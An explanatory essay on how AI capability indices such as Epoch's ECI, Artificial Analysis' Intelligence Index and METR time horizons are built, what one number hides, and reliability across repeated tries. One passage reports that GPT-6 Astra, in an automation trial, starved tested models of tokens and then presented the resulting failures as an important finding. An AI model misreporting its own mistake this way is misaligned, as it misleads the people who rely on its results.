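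A high score for "Claudiness" means that a model is better at computer work than at mathematics or vision, compared with other models at the same general level. It doesn't mean that the model is better or worse overall, because the method makes the second component uncorrelated with the first. This pattern of strengths matches Anthropic's aim at the time, which was to build a model for programming and other long tasks.

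Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and the analysis filled in each missing score with an average from the five most similar models. This could have exaggerated both components, because it makes similar models look even more alike. But the result fits the later gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on work from Epoch AI's staff.

### Deep and contingent worlds

The same essay describes two possible explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise or lower this ability, and raising it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

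The history of AI has examples of each. DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Reality is probably in between, with training in one subject helping a lot in some others and hardly at all in the rest.

Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. In a purely deep world, Anthropic's focus on programming and computer work should have made its models equally good at advanced mathematics, but it did not. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would make less sense if any good training improved everything. But they might do so even then, since direct practice could still be the fastest way to improve in a given industry.

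Anthropic's weakness in mathematics did not last, since its internal models helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The company may have trained its models specifically in mathematics, or a general improvement may have raised their mathematical ability along with their other abilities. An outsider who sees only the finished models can't tell which.

Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark for something unusual and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. The correlation should be strong in a deep world, even though nobody trained for the task, and weak or absent in a contingent world. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models fail also get more attention, which could make weak correlations seem more common than they are.

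Haznitrama and colleagues report a possible example. They gave ten models picture puzzles much like those on the Mensa test. The models' accuracy on the puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with their average score on 11 standard benchmarks. GPT-5 solved about 28 per cent of the puzzles, while Qwen3-VL-235B, an openly available model from Alibaba, solved about 49 per cent. A general ability that worked equally well on all tasks should not produce this result.

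Ten models are too few to settle the matter, since the 95 per cent confidence interval around the correlation of 0.09 runs from roughly −0.57 to 0.68. Some models may also have reasoned well but misread the pictures. When the researchers combined these puzzles with text versions and two other kinds of test, the overall score correlated at 0.86 with the standard average. The low correlation may therefore reflect how well models read pictures more than whether they have a general ability to reason.

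The historical ciphers that people solved with AI in autumn 2026 support the deep view instead, if developers had not trained their models to break such ciphers. Researchers could test this further by giving the same unsolved ciphers to many models of similar age and size. It would support the deep view if the models with the best general scores solved the most, and the contingent view if success depended mainly on which company had trained its models on codes and old documents.

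Training experiments would be more direct, because they change one thing at a time. Researchers could train copies of the same model, each on a different subject, and test all of them on every subject. In a deep world, the copy trained on chemistry would also improve at law, programming and chess, while in a contingent world it would improve mainly at chemistry. The copies would have the same size, starting point and date, so these could not explain the result. The researchers would have to rule out gains from merely learning the answer format and repeat the training with different random seeds.

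The answer would also affect forecasts. In a deep world, a company that finds a better way to train on mathematics can also expect progress in medicine, law and even subjects for which it has no data. In a contingent world, models can still become good at almost everything, but developers have to pay for each improvement separately. Progress would then slow first in subjects with little training data or few customers.

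## How is one number made from many tests, and what can be read from it?

Models' scores on different tests rise together closely enough for one number to summarise them, whatever the reason. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses these scores to estimate an ability that nobody can observe directly, while Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index takes a weighted average of them. Either index can rank models, but it is much harder to tell whether a ten-point gain means as much at the top of the scale as it did lower down.

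### Estimating a model's capability

A mark of 60 per cent means more on a hard exam than on an easy one. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, takes this into account by estimating how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time, on one scale. It can therefore compare students who took different exams. The ECI applies the method to AI models and treats each benchmark as if it were a single question. Epoch AI gives the formula as

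expected score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

*C* is the model's capability, its ECI score, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope *α* controls how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The logistic function *σ* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

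Epoch's example uses two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above both, so its expected scores are

WeirdML: *σ*(0.08 × 4.6) = *σ*(0.37) = 59%,

ARC-AGI: *σ*(0.21 × 4.6) = *σ*(0.97) = 72%.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
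| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better than WeirdML at separating models close to its own difficulty, but it stops being useful sooner as models improve. By the same formula, a model at 165 would score 98 per cent on ARC-AGI and 83 per cent on WeirdML, so only WeirdML would leave much room for a better model to score higher.

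A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best explain all the scores. It does not use release dates or the amount of training computation. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent, because a score near 0 or 100 per cent gives little information.

Most models have taken only a few of the benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible combinations. Overlapping results fill the gaps. Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test, a new model only a hard one, and a third model both. To keep the sums simple, let both tests have a slope of 0.1:

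1. The old model scores 50 per cent on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty.
2. The third model scores 73 per cent on the easy test, which puts it 10 points above the old model.
3. The third model scores 27 per cent on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 10 points above the third model.
4. The new model scores 50 per cent on the hard test, so it is 20 points above the old model.

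In reality the slopes are unknown too, so the program needs many such links.

The scores determine only how models and benchmarks compare with one another. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. Because the scale is arbitrary, GPT-5's 15 per cent higher score does not mean that it is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, the highest ECI score has risen from 122, for GPT-4 in March 2023, to 174.

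Epoch publishes each score with a 90 per cent credible interval. If a model's interval runs from 152 to 158, there is a 90 per cent probability that its capability lies in that range, provided the assumptions behind the method are right. The interval accounts for noise in the benchmark results and for the limited number of results per model. The two models that fix the scale have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

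The intervals don't allow for errors in the assumptions. A model's true capability could lie well outside its interval if its developer trained it on the test questions, if testers gave it too few tokens, or if the S-curve has the wrong shape. A score can also change when Epoch AI adds new models and benchmarks, even if the model's results stay the same.

### Taking a weighted average instead

The Intelligence Index is simpler. Artificial Analysis gives each model a score on nine benchmarks, multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Version 5.0, which came out in autumn 2026, gives equal weight to four categories:

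| Category | Benchmark | Weight | Private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (business projects) | 15% | Yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA (automating office software) | 5% | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) | 15% | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a computer terminal) | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific work in a terminal) | 15% | No |
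| | CritPt v2, hard subset (scientific problems) | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 15% | Yes |
| | HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | No |

A third of the weight for AA-Omniscience goes to how well a model avoids making up answers. The private benchmarks carry 60 per cent of the total weight. Keeping them private reduces the risk of contamination but also stops outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes.

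The Intelligence Index's weights are visible, so anyone can work out where a model's points came from. Scoring ten percentage points higher on FrontierCode adds 1.5 points to the index, while the same gain on GDP.pdf adds half a point. A reader who cares mainly about programming can also recalculate the index with different weights. In the ECI, the statistical fit determines each benchmark's influence.

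One disadvantage is that models' averages are comparable only if the models took the same tests, and Artificial Analysis has to keep changing the tests as they become too easy. Its list of 14 retired benchmarks includes MMLU-Pro, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, along with earlier versions of tests still in the index, such as Terminal-Bench 2.1. When version 4.0 introduced harder tests, the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, as VentureBeat reported, although no model had become worse. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights again for version 4.1. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of models, lists the totals from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately.

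The Intelligence Index is therefore useful for comparing current models but poor for tracking progress over several years. For that, Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses a second number, the Progress Index, which, like the ECI, is based on item response theory.

### Do ten points always mean the same gain?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, and says that in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. This would make the ECI an interval scale, on which equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. On the Celsius scale, which is an interval scale, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as one from 20 to 30, even though 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10.

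Epoch's claim follows from the formula in one exact sense. On any given benchmark, a gain of ten ECI points multiplies the odds of success by the same factor everywhere on the scale. The odds are the score divided by the difference between 100 per cent and the score. The factor is e^(10*α*), which varies by benchmark and is 2.2 for WeirdML and 8.2 for ARC-AGI.

This depends on the logistic curve, which the researchers chose because it is simple and roughly matches how scores rise. Other S-curves are possible. Some of them approach 100 per cent faster than they leave zero, and some do the opposite. Suppose three models come out a year apart and score 10, 50 and 90 per cent on the same benchmark. The gains in capability, in arbitrary units, depend on the curve:

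| Assumed curve | Gain from 10% to 50% | Gain from 50% to 90% | Progress seems to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.2 | 2.2 | steady |
| Complementary log-log, 1 − exp(−e^*x*) | 1.9 | 1.2 | slowing down |
| Log-log, exp(−e^(−*x*)) | 1.2 | 1.9 | speeding up |

All three curves fit these scores perfectly. Many benchmarks help, because the same models appear at different points on different curves, and some shapes will fit worse than others. But several shapes fit real benchmark scores about equally well. The comparison also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, only shifted or stretched. If each benchmark can have its own shape, stretching any part of the capability scale and bending the curves to match gives exactly the same predictions, so only the order of the models is certain.

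The choice of curve probably affects the gap between two similar models more than the trend over several years. The trend draws on many overlapping benchmarks, so a distortion that repeats in each of them partly averages out.

The choice of benchmarks may be a bigger problem. People who write benchmarks want tasks that current models get partly right, since those tasks separate the models. When models that reason at length appeared in 2024, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, programming and problems with several steps, which such models do best. Adding these tests to an index gives those skills more weight, so reasoning models can climb the rankings without becoming more capable in general.

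This could explain part of an apparent acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. Epoch AI has also looked for an acceleration in other measures, including an index made only from mathematics benchmarks, and found none on WeirdML. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so a change in the mix of tests can't affect it. Its steady trend is some evidence that the mix contributed to the acceleration elsewhere, but the evidence is weak because progress could have sped up in mathematics and not in the kind of work that WeirdML tests.

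### Why time horizons rise exponentially

METR's time horizon tries to avoid an arbitrary scale by measuring difficulty in human working time. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then has each model attempt the same tasks several times. It fits the curve

chance of success = *σ*(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *β* is the slope and *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and METR gives about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version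 of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

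A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work.

Graphs of the time horizon curve steeply upwards, while graphs of the ECI look much more like a straight line. The reason is in the formulas. If log *h* is the model's capability and log *t* is the task's difficulty, METR's formula is the same as Epoch's. When log *h* rises in a straight line, *h* itself grows exponentially. Ho and colleagues estimate that

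time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58),

with the result in minutes. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and each gain of that size makes the horizon 7.6 times as long. On the ECI's scale, Epoch found at its launch that a gain of 5 points roughly doubled the time horizon. The two graphs therefore show much the same progress on different vertical axes.

A model with a time horizon of 12 hours isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a horizon of 6 hours, even though the horizon is twice as long. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. If capability were proportional to hours, AI would have progressed more in those two and a half months than in its whole earlier history. A logarithmic scale avoids this odd conclusion.

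The exponential growth may also arise partly because the time a person needs tends to multiply as a problem gets harder for them. A mathematician might take a minute over a proof that would take a student a week, including the time to learn the methods, but few people would call the mathematician thousands of times more capable. Steady progress in ability could therefore produce exponential growth in human working time.

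Even equal steps on the logarithmic scale may not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

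The human times are uncertain too. As of January 2026, METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for this uncertainty. A systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its average times, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

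The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of this analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't affect how fast they grow. But the growth rate would be wrong if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check whether it had.

### What the index predicts

Ho and colleagues admit that no single number can fully describe a model's capability. They defend the index by showing what it can predict. They measure success with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

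The researchers compared the formula's predicted scores with the actual ones. The average *R*² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40, so one number per model can reproduce most of the differences in scores. These figures are weaker evidence of how well the formula would predict new results, because the researchers fitted it to the same scores.

Time horizons are a better test, since they were not among the scores behind the index. Ho and colleagues used about 60 per cent of the models with a known horizon to fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, then tested it on the rest. The *R*² was 0.85. Using single benchmarks instead of the index gave a median of 0.62 across the 18 with enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models in total. The combined index was itself tested on roughly ten models, and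 their release dates span several years, which can inflate the correlation as it does between benchmarks.

Two scales built largely from different tasks put roughly the same spacing between models, which weakens the objection that the intervals are arbitrary. But both scales use logistic curves and rely more on long reasoning and programming tasks at the upper end, so they could agree partly because they share distortions.

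The index did reasonably well at a simple forecast. Extending its trend in September 2024, just as reasoning models were arriving, would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. Ho and colleagues also used simulated data to test how quickly the index would reveal an acceleration. When progress doubled in speed, their method usually detected the change within two to three months. But when progress was steady, it still detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. These simulations assumed the logistic curve, so even on a scale with the right intervals, an apparent acceleration needs support from other evidence.

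### Which claims need more than a ranking?

A ranking is enough to say that one model is more capable than another, or that a new model has set a record. These claims don't depend on whether the points are equal in size. If two models' credible intervals overlap a lot, however, even their order is uncertain.

A ranking is also enough to answer some questions about speed, because the answers are in months, money or computation. One can measure how far one company is behind another by counting the months until its models reach the level of the other's old record. *AI Trends* tracks the cost per task of models that reach a given level on the Progress Index. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year, although their estimates range from no change to a fiftyfold fall. Their main calculation uses the distances between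 models' scores, but they also looked directly for models that matched an earlier one with less computation. Stretching the scale would not change the result of that direct comparison.

Other claims do need an interval scale, such as claims that progress is slowing down, that one release was a bigger leap than the last, or that models are improving twice as fast as before. A ranking can't settle these, because the number of new records depends on how often companies release models. The same total improvement sets ten records if a company releases it as ten small upgrades, but only one if it is released all at once.

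Important decisions now depend on such a claim. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI dramatically accelerates progress. One condition is overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence is that Anthropic's models have gained ECI points about twice as fast since that period.

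This doubling exaggerates the acceleration if points near the top of the scale are easier to gain than points lower down, and understates it if they are harder to gain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't tell how much METR's conclusion depends on the ECI. Researchers with the benchmark scores could still recalculate the speed-up using several curves, and using the same set of benchmarks before and after October 2025. If progress came out about twice as fast each time, the claim would no longer depend on one choice of scale.

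## What does a single score leave out?

Even on a perfect scale, two models with the same score can be good at different things. Suppose that Model A and Model B take four tests, and each averages 65 per cent:

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Mathematics | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Writing | 50 | 80 | −30 |
| Reading charts | 40 | 70 | −30 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **65** | **65** | **0** |
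| **With weights of 50, 20, 20 and 10 per cent** | **75** | **60** | **15** |
| **With weights of 10, 10, 50 and 30 per cent** | **54** | **72** | **−18** |

The second set of weights might suit a software company, which should choose Model A, while the third might suit a publisher, which should choose Model B. Both can read the results correctly and still disagree about which model is better, because they need different things.

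A's lead in the weighted average is the weighted average of its leads on the separate tests:

lead = Σ (weight of test *i* × A's lead on test *i*).

If model A beats model B on every test, A ranks first with any set of positive weights. The choice of weights decides the order only when each model leads on at least one test, so it helps to check whether that is the case before arguing about which weights are right.

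Real models can change order in the same way. Epoch AI also calculates versions of its Capabilities Index (ECI) from benchmarks in a single subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering. GPT-6 Astra's score of 170 in mathematics was a record. Gaps of two or three points could be partly noise, but they fit an older pattern that Epoch AI called Claudiness, in which Claude models were better at computer work than at mathematics.

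### Four scores instead of one

The differences are much larger between models and people. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI but do no better than guessing on GPQA's expert science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. Suppose a person scores 95 per cent on the puzzles and 28 per cent on the science questions, while a model scores 40 and 85. The formula behind the ECI gives each of them one capability number, and a higher number means a higher expected score on every benchmark. No two numbers could therefore predict that the person will do better on the puzzles and the model will do better on the science questions.

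In September 2026, researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published a version of the index with four skills. They treated nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models. In their method,

expected score = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *σ*(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *a*₃*θ*₃ + *a*₄*θ*₄ − *d*).

The four *θ*s are the test-taker's skills, and the *a*s are how much each skill counts on that benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is *d*, and *g* is the score for blind guessing, which is 0.25 if each question has four options. The curve *σ* is the same as in the ECI's formula. To see how this solves the problem, suppose the puzzles depend only on the first skill and the science questions only on the second, with weights of 1 and difficulties of 0. A test-taker with skills of 3 and −3 should then score 95 per cent on the puzzles, where guessing earns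 nothing, and about 29 per cent on the science questions.

A program estimated the skills and weights from the scores, and the researchers then named each skill after the benchmarks that depended on it most:

| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Where the best models stood at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
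| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, questions on chemistry and biology | Above every group of people |
| Agentic capabilities | Freelance projects, software engineering | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | Older question-and-answer tests | Below people, but nobody had tested recent models |

AI models' lead over human experts in science is less impressive than it looks. On one set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 80.9 per cent and experts in the field scored 43.3. But every model since 2023 scored above the human groups on the skill labelled "scientific reasoning", including models that nobody would have trusted to do research. The researchers concluded that these benchmarks mostly reward wide recall across a field. The questions therefore measure less than the label suggests.

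The result for fluid intelligence is probably out of date. The researchers extended the trend and expected models to reach expert level in spring 2027. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of puzzles, suggests that models may have reached it sooner.

The four skills were much better than a single skill at predicting scores the researchers had held back. But only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four skills. Without strong assumptions, different runs of the program found different sets of skills. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists at every skill, and assumed that each new model in a series, such as Claude Opus, would probably improve on the last.

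These assumptions affect the comparison with people. Experts had mostly taken the hard benchmarks and ordinary people the easy ones, so the experts' high position in fluid intelligence depends partly on the assumption that they can't be worse than ordinary people. That may be true, but a physicist isn't necessarily better than other people at puzzles with coloured squares. Testing the same people on both kinds of benchmark would replace the assumption with data.

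Even with both assumptions, the ten runs settled on two different solutions. In six runs, the best models had just reached the level of skilled generalists in agentic work and would not pass committees of experts until mid-2027. In the other four, they were about to pass every group of people, but were still below average people in fluid intelligence. Both solutions fit the scores equally well. More runs found the first solution, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true, because it may only have been easier for the program to find.

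The formula also lets a strong skill make up for a weak one, which real work often doesn't allow. An excellent programmer who misunderstands what the customer wants will write the wrong program. The researchers tried a version in which a test-taker needs all the relevant skills at once, but the software couldn't find a stable solution for it.

### Two models that tie on the index but not at work

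A model's results on real jobs show whether an index has missed something employers care about. For example, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 per cent on Epoch AI's own work and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on the ECI.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round, held in October. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Graders checked the work by hand against a list of requirements that Epoch would apply to its staff. A score of 65 per cent means the work met 65 per cent of the requirements.

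Such a score doesn't mean that the model could take over 65 per cent of the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission. The requirements a model meets may also be the easy ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A checklist might give credit for running the experiment, analysing the data and writing a clear report, but the mistake made the main conclusion worthless.

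In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had tied at 65 per cent. If the tasks and grading stayed comparable, Anthropic's next model gained 17 points in a few weeks and OpenAI's gained none. The 17-point gap might be partly luck. Its margin of error depends on how much the difference between the two models varies from task to task. With 11 tasks, as in October, a standard deviation of 15 points in that difference gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 27 points. A standard deviation of 30 points gives an interval of about −3 to 37, in which case the models might be equally good.

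The results may not apply to other employers. Epoch's staff write reports about AI, which has little in common with nursing or selling insurance, and graders in other offices might care less about a cluttered chart. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test difficult, but it makes the average understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

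Another test of professional work ranks the same two models the other way round. The research firm SemiAnalysis worked with 14 data suppliers to create GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, despite finding it bad at software engineering, and describes Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. Epoch's result may therefore be a good guide for a small research organisation but a poor one for a chip designer.

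GDPx isn't a neutral sample of the economy either. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose the fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. A test that weighted fields by their share of the workforce might produce a third ranking.

The scores vary between tests even more than the ranking of the models does, so the percentage of human work that AI appears able to do depends on the test. The best model scored only 12 per cent on GDPx when the test came out in early November. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis, the best success rate rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). These figures are compatible with Epoch's 65 per cent because the tasks and scoring differ.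 If Epoch had given credit only for work that fully met its standard for employees, every model would have scored zero.

Mollick (2026) calls such uneven abilities "jagged" in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. After trying Fable 5.2 before its release, Mollick judged it close to expert level at most intellectual work on a computer, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The gaps were no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, which made them harder to describe. They are also harder to test for, because benchmark designers must decide in advance what failure would look like.

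### Right nine times out of ten

An average can also hide how reliable a model is. Suppose that Model X has a 90 per cent chance of getting any question right, however often it tries. Model Y always gets 90 per cent of the questions right and always gets the other 10 per cent wrong. Both average 90 per cent, but they behave very differently when they answer each question several times:

| Share of questions on which the model is | Model X | Model Y |
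|---|---|---|
| right on a single try | 90% | 90% |
| right at least once in four tries | 99.99% | 90% |
| right on all four tries | 66% | 90% |
| right on most of five tries | 99% | 90% |

In general, if a model's chance of success on question *i* is *pᵢ*, a benchmark that asks each question once estimates the average of the *pᵢ*. The share of questions the model gets right *k* times in a row is the average of *pᵢ*^*k*, which also depends on how the chances vary between questions. Measuring that variation takes repeated runs, in which X gets different questions wrong each time and Y gets the same ones wrong.

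Which model is better depends on how people use it. Someone who can run a model five times and take the most common answer should choose X, because its mistakes mostly cancel out, whereas Y repeats the same ones every time. But if a company has 50 invoices of a kind that Y can handle, Y will process them all correctly, while X will get about five wrong, and nobody will know which five. Y is also safe to use on its own if people can recognise in advance which questions it will fail.

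A benchmark that reports only whether a model succeeds at least once in several tries would put X far ahead. Such a score helps show what a model can do, but it is a poor guide to whether the model will do it again.

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, published in November 2026, measures this kind of reliability on questions that people find easy. In one, the model has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 136 groups of questions, each with an original and three variations that differ in wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). For the strictest score, a model has to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related versions of a question.

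Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best were nearly always right on single tries but averaged only 85.8 per cent on the strict score. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4 per cent. It trailed on Epoch's work but was the most reliable on these simple questions. The differences were much larger among cheaper and faster models. In a comparison of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all succeeded at least once in nearly every family, but their strict scores ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 per cent.

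The models therefore usually have the ability to answer these questions but sometimes fail to use it. A model may fail a family because it makes occasional random mistakes, like X, or because it always fails one of the variations, like Y. Repeating the same question shows which is the cause. A majority vote helps with random mistakes but not with a variation that the model always gets wrong.

The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail at simple tasks in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also looked for "shock value", meaning that a failure would seem absurd in such a capable model. This process excluded questions that every model reliably answers, which must include most of the easy questions people could ask. This may be why Mollick used Fable 5.2 at length without finding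 simple errors to be the main problem.

A total score also hides a pattern in the mistakes. Vision was involved in 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. These failures will rarely affect someone who uses a model only to edit documents, but they may often affect someone who uses it to read labels in photographs.

### When one number is enough

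Publishing a profile of many scores instead of a total requires more data. Suppose a model has taken six benchmarks, and each result has a random error of 10 points. The average of all six has an error of about 4 points. If the benchmarks are split among four skills, each skill has one or two results, and its score has an error between 7 and 10 points. A reader may then mistake noise for a strength or a weakness. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's researchers had this problem with their sparse table and added assumptions to compensate.

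A single score is compact and surprisingly informative. Ho and colleagues found that it can predict METR's time horizons better than a typical single benchmark does. A journalist or minister who has time for one figure will learn more from a good index than from whichever benchmark a company chose to advertise.

An index is most useful for following progress over years. Researchers have rarely run old and new models on the same tests, and a chart of dozens of benchmarks would be mostly short lines that stop when each test becomes too easy. With a single scale, researchers can notice a change in the overall pace. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, above what the trend in reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. Making that comparison from a profile of skills would have required testing the same skills throughout.

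A single score is enough when the gaps between models are large or the uses are varied. Someone who wants an assistant for many kinds of everyday jobs can reasonably choose any model near the top of an index, since its strengths and weaknesses will partly balance out. A researcher can also use an index, as Gringras and Salahshoor did, to check whether a study tested an outdated model. If one model is 30 points ahead of another on the ECI, it will probably be better at almost any task that the benchmarks resemble.

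A buyer choosing between two models with nearly equal scores has good reason to try both on its own work, and the trial can be quite small. For example, a firm might give both models 20 typical jobs and find that one does better on 16. If the models were equally good, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. The firm doesn't have to decide how much weight to give mathematics or vision, because its jobs already contain them in the right proportions.

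A government worried about a dangerous ability needs a measure of that specific ability. Epoch's cybersecurity version of the ECI comes closer to this than the general index does. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026, the best model anyone could download, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on it. The best restricted models had scored about the same six or seven months earlier. Defenders can use this lag to estimate how long they have before attackers can run today's best hacking models on their own computers.

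Before a company lets a model do a job unsupervised, it also needs to know how often the model fails at that job and how much harm a failure could do. A model that pays 1,000 invoices a day and gets 99.5 per cent of them right makes about five mistakes a day. That may be acceptable if the mistakes are small and easy to reverse, but not if one of them could send the company's savings to the wrong account.

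## Can general intelligence be defined so that one number measures it?

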